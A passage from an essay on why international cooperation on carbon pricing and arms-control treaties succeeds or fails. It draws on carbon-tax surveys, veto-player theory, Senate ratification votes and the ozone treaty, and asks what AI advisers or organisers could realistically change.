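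Douenne and Fabre call this motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits a conclusion they already hold. But some of the doubt was reasonable. The French government had kept most of the revenue from its last increase in the tax, so people had reason to doubt that it would pay a dividend. Anyone who suspected the researchers of favouring the tax also had reason to give more weight to bad news they reported about it.

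The same survey also contains the best evidence for the optimists' side. In a later summary, Douenne and Fabre estimate that being convinced they would gain made people about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax. In the 2020 paper, they calculated that approval could reach 90% if everyone held correct beliefs about their own gain, the effect on the poor and the effect on pollution. Beliefs therefore matter a great deal, and the difficulty is getting people to believe a true statement. An AI that could answer objections at length might do this better than a single line in a questionnaire.

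A survey about a hypothetical dividend can't show how people respond to a real one. In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support*, Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied the two countries that were paying one. In Canada, they surveyed the same people five times between February 2019 and May 2020, as the government introduced its charge and rebate. The panel covered five provinces, two of which had the federal rebate. In Switzerland, which had paid rebates for more than a decade, they surveyed 1,050 people in December 2019.

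Few people knew how much money they were getting back. In Ontario, 24% of respondents could place their rebate within the correct C$100 range, and in Saskatchewan 19% could. In Switzerland, where the money arrives as a discount on health insurance, 85% did not know they had received any. Support in Canada hardly changed over the five survey rounds, and it depended far more on party than on money. By the last round, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan favoured carbon pricing, compared with 13% of Conservative supporters.

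The researchers then showed some respondents exactly how much they had received. In Switzerland this raised support for the existing tax by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect, but did not raise support for a higher tax. In Canada it did not raise support at all. Canadians who learned their true rebate became more likely to think that they were losing money overall, even though most were gaining. They may have underestimated the rebate but underestimated what they paid in tax even more, so that the exact rebate alone looked disappointing.

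The Carbon Tax Center (2022), an American group that campaigns for carbon taxes, objected that neither country was a fair test, because the Swiss dividend was small and putting it on an insurance form was almost designed to hide it, while Canada's scheme was new and covered only some provinces. One of the researchers, writing for the Smart Prosperity Institute (2022), agreed that posting cheques might make the rebate more visible. Canada began paying the rebate separately, four times a year, in 2022, but the government still abolished the charge three years later. This weakens the objection, though it doesn't prove that visible rebates never work, because inflation and an unpopular prime minister also contributed to the abolition.

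### Conflict at home or free riding abroad

These cases cast doubt on how much free riding between countries can explain the world's inaction. If governments held back for fear of free riders, they should act when others act and stop when others stop. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, found little evidence of this. When the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, most other rich countries went ahead without it. They argue that climate policy depends on the strength of the winners and losers inside each country. Australia's repeal fits this account well, since it followed a change of government at home and no particular change abroad.

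Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied that a country can free ride without responding to other countries' policies. In Barrett's treaty model, a country's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Free riding is also compatible with some action, because each country will still make the emissions cuts whose benefits to it exceed their costs. The evidence that governments ignore one another's policies therefore counts against the idea that they are waiting for others to move first, but it doesn't rule out free riding.

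Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, explain why the domestic conflict is so bitter. Some people own assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields and coal plants, and strict climate policy would make many of these worthless. Others own assets that climate change threatens, such as farms and coastal houses, and inaction would slowly make many of those worthless too. Both sides' livelihoods are at stake, so a dispute over a tax rate can become one over which industries and towns survive. The balance can also shift, because the owners of new wind farms have an interest in climate policy.

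The division between losers and beneficiaries is less clear in practice. A pension fund may own both oil shares and seaside property. The owner of a house threatened by the sea may prefer to lobby for a sea wall that protects that house rather than for emission cuts that protect every house a little. This is also free riding, but within a country rather than between countries.

The shipping talks help to separate the effect of free riding from that of conflict over who loses. The charge would have applied to ships under every flag, and ports could have enforced it against ships from countries that stayed out, so countries had little opportunity to free ride. Oil producers still opposed it, which suggests that conflict over who loses can stop a measure even when free riding is largely prevented. Elsewhere the two obstacles reinforce each other. A steelmaker that opposes a carbon price can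 truthfully say that it competes with foreign firms that don't pay one.

### What protected the prices that survived

Carbon prices don't always fail. Some have lasted for decades, and the differences between them and the failures are informative.

| Carbon price | Who pays it directly | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's tax, 1991 | Fuel suppliers, at first with lower rates for industry | Still in force |
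| EU's first market, 2005 | Power stations, factories, airlines and, since 2024, ships | Still in force |
| Australia's price, 2012 | Large emitters | Repealed in 2014 |
| France's tax, 2014 | Fuel suppliers, who pass it on to drivers and households | Planned rises abandoned in 2018 |
| Canada's fuel charge, 2019 | Fuel suppliers, who pass it on to drivers and households | Ended in 2025 |
| Canada's industrial price, 2019 | Large emitters | Kept when the fuel charge ended |
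| Washington State's market, 2023 | Large emitters and fuel suppliers | Voters refused to repeal it in 2024 |

The EU's first market is the most important of these. It covers about 45% of the bloc's emissions, and its cap falls by 4.3% a year between 2024 and 2027, according to *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2025), a factsheet from the Climate Secretariat of Ireland's climate advisory council. The power stations and factories in the scheme emitted roughly half as much in 2024 as in 2005, though subsidies for renewable energy account for part of the fall.

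Free permits did much to protect the scheme. Suppose a steelworks emits 100 tonnes, permits cost €70 per tonne, and the government gives it permits for 80 tonnes. It buys the other 20 for €1,400 instead of paying €7,000 for all 100. Cutting one more tonne still saves it €70, as it would without free permits, because it has one fewer permit to buy. The scheme can therefore spare the firms with most to lose without removing their reason to cut emissions. For years the price was also too low to hurt anyone much, and the public rarely saw it because it was an unlabelled part of their electricity bills.

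However, the protection has to continue, and industry keeps asking for more. Free permits for steel, cement and similar goods are due to end by 2034, as a charge on imports replaces them. In July 2026, ten governments demanded that industry be allowed to pollute for up to a decade longer than the rules allowed (Makuch, 2026, *10 EU countries demand up to extra decade of carbon pollution permits*). The next day, the Commission published a proposal that would extend the free permits to 2038. The market has survived partly because policymakers made concessions to the concentrated losers whenever they pressed hard enough.

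Canada's two carbon prices are useful to compare because the same government introduced them at about the same time. Olson's reasoning suggests that the price on large firms should have ended, since each firm had a great deal at stake, but the price on scattered consumers ended instead. The industrial scheme charges firms only for emissions above a standard for their sector, which protects them much as free permits do. Australia's price was also aimed at large firms, but it ended after the opposition persuaded voters that it was a tax on their electricity.

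Washington State is the most encouraging case. In 2021 its legislature passed a law to cap emissions, sell permits and spend the revenue on transport, clean energy and other projects. BP, which had paid about $13 million to help defeat the 2018 measure, supported this one. When opponents forced a vote on repeal in 2024, about 62% of voters chose to keep the law, although critics blamed it for higher petrol prices. By then the law was funding projects around the state, and the people who benefited from them had a reason to defend it.

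### Would AI organisers change the arithmetic?

An AI could make it cheaper to organise scattered people by finding everyone who stands to gain, explaining the measure, collecting their money and writing to their representatives. If each of the 100 million people in Olson's example paid just $1 to take part, the campaign would have $100 million. If that money raised the measure's chance of passing by 50 percentage points, the campaign would be worth an expected $10 to each person.

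But each person's dollar is only a hundred-millionth of the fund. If every dollar counts equally, giving it brings that person a hundred-thousandth of a cent. Everyone is still better off letting others contribute, as they were without AI. The cost of taking part has fallen, but each person's stake is still $20 and one contribution still makes almost no difference.

The AI could collect pledges that bind only if, say, 50 million people sign. Nobody would then risk wasting a dollar on a campaign that never started, but anyone who expected 60 million signatures could stay out and still expect the campaign to go ahead. The AI could also use Olson's remedy and offer people a private benefit. For example, an assistant that found people savings on their energy bills might recruit them to a campaign at the same time.

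The best reason to expect a larger effect is that people don't decide whether to take part only by calculating what they stand to gain. Millions vote although a single vote almost never decides an election. A sense of duty too mild to get someone to a meeting may still be enough to get them to tap a screen. If so, making it easier to take part could bring in a great many people, even though each still has little at stake.

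Two things would limit how much AI could help the scattered beneficiaries of carbon pricing by making it easier to organise. A legislator who knows that a message took no effort to send learns little from it about how the sender will vote. AI would also make organising easier for anyone else with a grievance, including firms with AI lobbyists of their own. The yellow vests started without a party or union behind them and spread through an online petition and social media. Those tools helped scattered losers before they helped scattered winners, perhaps because people who notice higher fuel prices need less persuading that they have something to fight for.

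An AI might achieve more by looking for groups that would gain a lot from carbon pricing. Heat-pump makers, insulation firms and towns that hope for a battery factory have as much reason to lobby as an oil company does, and they are few enough to coordinate easily.

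## Veto players and supermajority votes on treaties

A well-organised coalition can still lose if the rules allow a minority to block it. The United States can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present consent, and in several UN forums one country can stop a decision that all the others want.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, compares political systems by their veto players, the people and bodies that must agree to any change in policy. The win set is the range of proposals that every veto player prefers to existing policy, so policy stays the same when the win set is empty. The win set shrinks as veto players are added and as their preferences move further apart.

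Suppose a carbon tax is €10 a tonne and two coalition parties must both agree to any change. One wants €30, the other wants €40, and each prefers whichever rate is closer to its ideal. The first would accept any rate between €10 and €50 and the second any rate between €10 and €70, so they can agree on any rate between €10 and €50. Adding a third party that wants €35 would not change this range, because that party would accept any rate between €10 and €60. A third party that wants €15 would narrow the range to between €10 and €20, and if the third party wanted €5, no change could pass.

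Tsebelis uses Europe's single market to show what happens when governments lose their vetoes. Until 1987 the member governments normally took decisions unanimously, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act let a large majority outvote the rest on many subjects. Governments then considered hundreds of new laws and completed the single market within five years. The voting rule doesn't fully explain this, since every government had to ratify the Act and so must already have wanted some of what followed. But Tsebelis also found that European governments with more veto players passed fewer significant labour laws.

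The American record looks like a counterexample. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws when the parties shared control of the government as when one party held all of it. Tsebelis replies that even a party that controls the whole government usually needs some votes from its opponents, because the Senate's filibuster lets senators prolong debate on a bill unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it.

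### A hundred senators

Suppose each of the hundred senators has an ideal strength for a treaty, from 1 to 100, with one senator at each number. Existing policy has a strength of 40, and senators vote for whichever option is closer to their ideal. A proposal of 58 wins the votes of the 51 senators from 50 upwards. At 60, the senator at 50 no longer prefers the proposal, and it fails. A simple majority can therefore pass anything between 40 and 60.

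Suppose 100 senators each prefer a different policy strength, from 1 to 100, and current policy is at 40. Under a two-thirds rule, a treaty needs 67 votes, so one that strengthens the policy needs every senator from 34 upwards. The senator at 34 already finds 40 too strong and will vote against it. A weaker treaty would also fail, since only 39 senators want one. The win set is therefore empty, meaning that no treaty can replace the current policy, although 60 senators want a stronger one.

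The outcome depends on the starting point as well as the voting rule. The figures below are the limits of what could pass.

| Existing policy | With 51 votes | With 60 votes, as for most bills | With 67 votes, as for treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Up to 80 | Up to 62 | Up to 48 |
| 40 | Up to 60 | Up to 42 | Nothing |
| 60 | Down to 42 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 80 | Down to 22 | Down to 40 | Down to 54 |

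An AI adviser would be most useful where the win set, the range of proposals that can beat current policy, is small but not empty. For example, if passage takes 60 votes and current policy is at 40 on a 100-point policy scale, a proposal at 45 could fail while one at 41 could pass. A human drafter could easily miss such a narrow range.

Advice could also correct a mistake about existing policy. Suppose senators think that current safeguards have a strength of 40, but an AI shows that they have serious gaps and amount to only 25. The senator at 34 would then support anything between 25 and 43, with no change in preferences. This is the best case for advice in the example, but the correction has to reach enough people. Winning over only the senator at 34 would achieve nothing, because the senator at 35, who also finds 40 too strong, would then have the deciding vote. If policy actually is at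 40, supporters of a stronger treaty have to change the minds of seven senators.

Adding a second issue could also win the missing votes. A treaty of strength 50 has 55 supporters and needs 12 more, the senators from 34 to 45. It would move policy ten points further from what the senator at 34 wants. If the treaty came with money for weapons laboratories that all 12 valued at more than ten points, they would vote for it, and it would pass as long as the money didn't drive away any of the original 55 supporters.

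But if the senators hold accurate beliefs, keep their aims and have nothing to trade, no adviser can find a treaty that will pass, because none exists. The adviser could at most tell supporters this, which might save them years of drafting.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. President Clinton signed it on 24 September 1996, but the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, leaving supporters 19 short of the 67 they needed. Only four Republicans voted for it, and a last attempt by leaders of both parties to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, had failed earlier that day, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). It was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, as the Arms Control Association's *Senate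 Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* noted.

An adviser who could predict the vote would have told the treaty's supporters to delay, but it's less clear that the adviser could have found them 19 more votes. According to the International Information Programs' *Congressional Report*, many opponents said they supported the country's own moratorium on testing, which had begun in 1992. Without the treaty, they could keep the moratorium and remain free to end it, so existing policy was already close to ideal for a senator who wanted both.

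Opponents also claimed that other countries could cheat without being caught and that the United States might need tests to maintain its own weapons. Evidence since then has gone against both claims. The treaty's monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's tests, and in 2012 an expert panel of the US National Academies concluded that the country could maintain its weapons without testing and had become better at detecting secret tests. President Obama had promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, he lacked the votes, and Republicans gained six Senate seats the next year. No president has asked the Senate to vote again, so nobody knows how many senators the new evidence would have persuaded.

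The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states it names have ratified it, so American ratification alone would not be enough. Those states all had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. The aim was to bind every country that might be able to build a bomb, but the rule gave each of them a veto. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified, including 35 of the 44. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the other nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Indonesia was the most recent of the 44 to ratify, in February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

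Even if each of the 44 countries had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10% (0.95⁴⁴). Their decisions aren't independent, because India and Pakistan watch each other, and China has reason to wait for the United States. One country's ratification might therefore lead others to ratify, but its refusal can delay several of them.

The treaty has nevertheless achieved a good deal without coming into force. Its organisation runs a worldwide monitoring network, and only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century. But the arrangement is fragile. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026), although neither has announced a test since. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts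 on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect and that a shortage of money threatens the monitoring.

### Kyoto and the bioweapons talks

A veto can shape a treaty before anyone votes on it. On 25 July 1997, five months before the climate conference in Kyoto, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions in the same period.

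The resolution had no legal force, but 34 senators can block a treaty and 95 had stated their terms. Those terms conflicted with an agreement made in Berlin in 1995, when governments, including the American one, decided that the next treaty would place no new commitments on developing countries. No text could satisfy both the Senate and the countries that relied on the Berlin agreement. The negotiators in Kyoto kept to that agreement. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

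The Senate had published its conditions, so the negotiators didn't lack information. An AI could perhaps have proposed limits for developing countries that started very loose and tightened as those countries grew richer. Some senators who favoured a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, voted for the resolution and might have accepted such limits. But China and India would have had to accept them too, and they had good reason to hold the rich countries to their promises.

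One government's refusal ended the talks on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but provides no inspectors to check that countries comply. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would require them to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support it and that no redrafting would make it acceptable. The negotiating group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year.

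The Americans argued that inspectors would miss secret programmes, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. They also argued that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. These objections were partly technical, and some independent experts shared the doubts about detection. If those doubts were right, politics had not blocked a known remedy. An AI might help by designing an inspection that reveals only whether a laboratory is breaking the rules. But the United States also had more to protect than most countries, with the largest biotechnology industry and a large biodefence programme. Many of its allies were willing to accept the same draft.

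### What it took to ratify New START

The Senate can still approve an arms treaty when supporters have something to trade. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Senate approved it on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. With 97 senators voting, it needed 65 votes. All 58 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it, so it needed at least seven Republican votes, and it got 13.

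The Obama administration had worked for months to win those votes. It planned to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons, including about $4 billion it added in November 2010 during talks with Jon Kyl, the Republicans' chief negotiator on the treaty. Obama also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit American missile defences. The Senate attached conditions to its resolution of approval, including one that called on the president to seek talks with Russia about shorter-range nuclear weapons.

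Kyl voted against the treaty anyway, but enough of his colleagues accepted the bargain. Endorsements from military commanders and former Republican secretaries of state, including Henry Kissinger and Colin Powell, probably also helped, because Republican senators had reason to trust them.

In the example of the hundred senators, this is the second issue that makes an empty win set non-empty. An AI might have found the terms faster or won the same votes with less money. But it would still have had to offer the opponents something they wanted, which was more spending on the weapons that many of the treaty's strongest supporters hoped to abolish.

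### Forums where any country can object

Many international bodies decide by consensus, meaning a decision passes if no member formally objects. In Tsebelis's theory, this rule makes change hardest, because every member is a veto player and the one furthest from the rest limits what can be agreed.

Governments negotiated the test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. India blocked the text there in August 1996, before countries could sign it. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international federation of doctors against nuclear war, gives the result as 158 votes in favour and three against, from India, Bhutan and Libya. But India was also one of the 44 states whose ratification the treaty required, so it could still keep the treaty from entering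 into force.

Thirty years later, a declaration on preparing for pandemics followed the same route. In July 2026 diplomats circulated the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026). Under a silence procedure, a text goes forward unless a government objects before a deadline. Leaders were due to approve the declaration by consensus on 25 September, but the United States and a few other countries objected. The American delegate complained of "divisive ideologies" and of references to the unfinished annex to the pandemic agreement, according to *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (Fletcher, 2026). The European Union and India also had reservations but did not block it.

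The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October by a vote of 153 to 3, after a delay of less than three weeks. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against it, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). However, the declaration is not binding, and the Assembly cannot complete the annex by a vote.

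The talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, stayed in a forum that decides by consensus. After 13 years of discussion, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in favour of binding rules.

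Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed but partisan account of the last night of the talks; he works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The majority first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, it replaced the protocol with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By two in the morning, the text no longer specified whether the result would be binding, and Russia still objected. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been cut. The parties agreed to that version, which gives them until 2028 to elaborate an instrument, again by consensus.

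The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The delegates went through at least five versions in a day, so they didn't fail for lack of wording. An AI could have produced thousands, but every version that committed Russia to negotiate rules would have met the same objection.

A good adviser might still have helped the majority judge whether the objection was final. Delegates reported hearing that Russia's chief negotiator had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Negotiators sometimes exaggerate such limits to get better terms. If an AI could have shown that Russia was bluffing, the majority could have held out for more. If it could have shown that the limit was real, the majority could have taken the treaty elsewhere years ago.

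### Ways round a veto

Governments have several ways to avoid a veto, and each gives something up.

A US president can make an international agreement without the Senate's two-thirds vote, either alone, within the limits of presidential power, or with simple majorities in both chambers of Congress. The United States makes the great majority of its international agreements in these ways. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on his own authority in 2016. In the final hours of the talks, American negotiators had insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the clause on rich countries' economy-wide emissions targets, because a binding target might have required the Senate's consent. The agreement was also easy to leave. The United States withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026.

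In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), the legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that agreements the Senate approved as treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. This may be partly because presidents send the Senate agreements that already have wide support. The federal policy on DNA screening involves a similar trade-off. The White House issued it without needing a vote in Congress, but it may be less durable as a result.

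Countries that want a treaty can also write one without those that don't. In 1996, the convention under which countries now discuss autonomous weapons produced only weak limits on landmines. Canada invited willing governments to a separate process, and in December 1997, 122 countries signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. More than 160 eventually joined, and some that didn't still stopped exporting mines. But the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided that they could no longer safely give up a weapon that Russia kept, and they left the treaty. Løvold wants supporters of rules on autonomous weapons to look for another forum too. Russia and the United States probably wouldn't join a treaty made that way, although their weapons are among those it most needs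 to cover.

A third method is to count silence as consent. The International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks, bind all members of the World Health Organization (WHO) except those that opt out. When the WHO's assembly amended them in June 2024, governments had a fixed period in which to reject the changes. No parliament had to act for the amendments to take effect internationally. They took effect in September 2025, 15 months after adoption, while the test ban has waited 30 years. An opt-out rule works well when most governments are willing but slow, though it does little about a determined opponent. The United States and Italy both rejected the amendments. The regulations also carry no penalty for a government that accepts them and then fails to report an outbreak.

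If members of the ozone treaty can't reach consensus, two thirds of them can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds the rest. Members gave up their veto over these decisions in advance, when few of them could know which ones they would dislike.

Diplomats and lawyers already know all these methods. An AI could help them choose, for example by estimating how many countries would join a treaty that left out the great powers. It could also look for a procedure nobody has tried. But a government that benefits from its veto will resist a move to a forum where it has none, and changing a consensus rule usually requires consensus.

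### The case for vetoes

Tsebelis notes that people who like existing policy should also like the rules that make it hard to change. Someone who wants a strong law on DNA screening has reason to resent the Senate's 60-vote rule until the law passes and to be grateful for it afterward. Vetoes also protect minorities from having to pay for whatever a majority wants, and they make promises more believable, because an investor can rely on a policy that the next government can't easily repeal.

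The armed forces use vetoes to prevent catastrophes. Two American officers must turn their keys to launch a land-based nuclear missile, so that one person's error or breakdown cannot start a war. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, according to one officer on board, and Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped talk him out of it. In both cases, doing nothing is the safe option. A veto is far more dangerous when the risk comes from inaction, as it does when orders for DNA go unscreened.

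Superhuman advice could weaken or strengthen this argument. If an AI reliably finds the flaws in a proposal before anyone votes, legislatures have less need for slow procedures to catch them. But if many legislators rely on the same AI and it is wrong, a slower second chamber might be the only body to notice the error. AI will also let governments draft new policies much faster, which gives hasty ones more chances to pass.

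American treaty rules provide less of this protection than the two-thirds vote suggests. In 1972 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve a treaty limiting missile defences, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate. In the example of the hundred senators, the two-thirds rule would protect a policy of 60 from a majority that wanted to weaken it. That protection is lost if the president can withdraw alone, yet a new treaty still needs 67 votes.

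## What cheaper technology changes and what it leaves

Nobody would need a treaty if the safe option cost every buyer less than the dangerous one. Suppose a factory pays 12 cents per unit of electricity from a coal-burning grid, and AI-designed solar panels and batteries let it make its own for 6. The owner will switch to save money, even if she doesn't care about the climate or trust other countries to do their part, and she won't have to wait for 67 senators to approve a treaty. In Barrett's treaty model, countries act alone once the cost of acting falls below what each gains from a safer world. Here the cost falls below zero, so even a buyer who expects no benefit from a cooler climate will act. This is the strongest argument against the pessimists because it doesn't require the AI to change anyone's mind.

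Something close to this has happened in Pakistan. Grid electricity was expensive and unreliable, and Chinese solar panels had become very cheap, so households, farmers and factories bought them. In 2024 the country imported about 17 gigawatts of panels, more than a third of its total power station capacity, although panels produce far less electricity per gigawatt. No treaty required this, and the government had not planned for it. The government had promised to pay many power stations whether or not they ran, so the remaining grid customers were left with a larger share of the bill.

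### How the ozone treaty came about

Protecting the ozone layer is the usual example of technology making cooperation easy. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer.

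Spray cans were easy to change because a pump worked nearly as well and cost little. Some companies dropped CFC sprays in 1975, and the United States banned most of them from 1978 without waiting for other countries. Refrigerators and air conditioners needed a new chemical. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified a leading candidate in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. But manufacturers stopped most of this research around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no government seemed likely to force customers to pay the difference.

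British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1986 DuPont changed its position and came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's money in the air*, explain the commercial reasons. The ban on sprays had left American producers with too much capacity and thin profits. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few rivals could make them, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and it preferred a treaty that would bind its European competitors too. Its own scientists had also calculated that growing CFC production would do serious damage.

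A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

Poorer countries had less reason to join, since they had caused little of the damage and their use of refrigerators was growing. But members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing more trade as membership grew. Barrett (2008) notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that members never had to impose this ban because the threat was enough. From 1990, a fund financed by rich countries also paid poorer countries' costs of switching from CFCs. India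 had been planning to expand its CFC production, but it joined in 1992 after its export market shrank and members promised it money, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. By June 2026, the fund had approved about $4.5 billion for 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

Every country has ratified the treaty, which has ended about 99% of the production of ozone-destroying chemicals. The ozone hole was unusually large in 2026, but NOAA (2026), the American agency that helps monitor it, blamed the weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. But recovery could come up to a decade late, partly because factories leak ozone-destroying chemicals they use as raw materials (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026).

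### How much the treaty contributed

Some writers argue that the substitutes were ready before the negotiations, so the treaty only confirmed what industry was about to do. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested this by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. She compared these counts with those for other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone.

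Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the numbers were hardly rising. After the treaty, patents rose by 400% and articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. A second method, which weighted the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes more closely, gave smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

Patent filings climbed gradually after governments signed, and the rise became statistically significant only in 1989. If the companies had finished the work earlier and kept it secret, we would expect a burst of filings immediately after the signing. Chemists had known most of the molecules for decades, but the companies still had to test whether they were poisonous, find a cheap way to make them and redesign equipment to use them.

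The known CFC substitutes still mattered a great deal, because without them governments would probably not have risked a 50% cut, and DuPont would have had nothing to gain from one. But the substitutes had been available in 1981, when the companies shelved them. If an AI had given DuPont a finished recipe that year, it would have changed little unless the product was about as cheap as CFCs, because it took the treaty to create customers for a more expensive one.

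In Dugoua's more encouraging account of what happened next, the first treaty required cuts that companies thought they could manage. Because the treaty was binding, they invested in research, which lowered the cost of further cuts and made a total ban easier to negotiate. AI could shorten each round by doing the research faster, but governments would still have to agree on the first binding step.

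Conditions were also unusually favourable. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so buyers barely noticed the more expensive substitutes. As Barrett points out, the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the substitutes. An oil company has no such advantage in making solar panels, which is one reason owners of fossil fuel assets resist climate policy so strongly.

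### Solar power, batteries and emissions

Solar power has come much closer than the CFC substitutes to being bought on its merits alone. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from a new large solar farm cost about 42 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024. The cost of installing large batteries, which store the power for the evening, fell by 93% over the same period. Solar supplied about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 and 7% in 2024. More than a fifth of new cars in 2024 were electric.

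Political decisions helped make solar power cheap. Manufacturers learned to cut costs largely by making more panels, and for years they could sell those panels only because of government subsidies. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and China supported its panel factories. A capable AI might find some of these improvements by calculation, which would reduce the need for subsidised sales, though nobody knows by how much.

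Clean energy has become cheaper, but emissions have not yet fallen with its cost. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025 because clean energy grew more slowly than global energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025). The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that these emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Solar, wind and electric vehicles met two thirds of the growth in energy demand. But the 1.9% fall in emissions from oil was probably a temporary response to the shortage caused by the Iran conflict, and the researchers don't think clean energy is growing fast enough yet for a lasting decline. Emissions from clearing land rose, so total carbon dioxide emissions increased from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes (CSIRO's *Global carbon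 budget* (2026)).

The optimists could still be right despite these figures. Emissions would presumably be higher if solar power still cost 42 cents, and a technology that grows this quickly can soon meet all new demand and begin to replace existing sources. But about four fifths of the world's energy still comes from fossil fuels, and the clean option usually costs more in steelmaking, cement and long-distance flight.

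### What slows a cheap technology

Existing equipment is hard to displace because its owner has already paid for it. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, half for building the plant and half for fuel and upkeep. If solar power with storage costs $50, a new coal plant isn't worth building. But the owner of an old one will keep running it as long as the electricity sells for more than $35. Barrett observed in 2008 that the coal plants then under construction would last 40 or 50 years, so some could run past 2050. AI could lead them to close sooner, without a government order, by bringing the cost of solar power with storage below $35.

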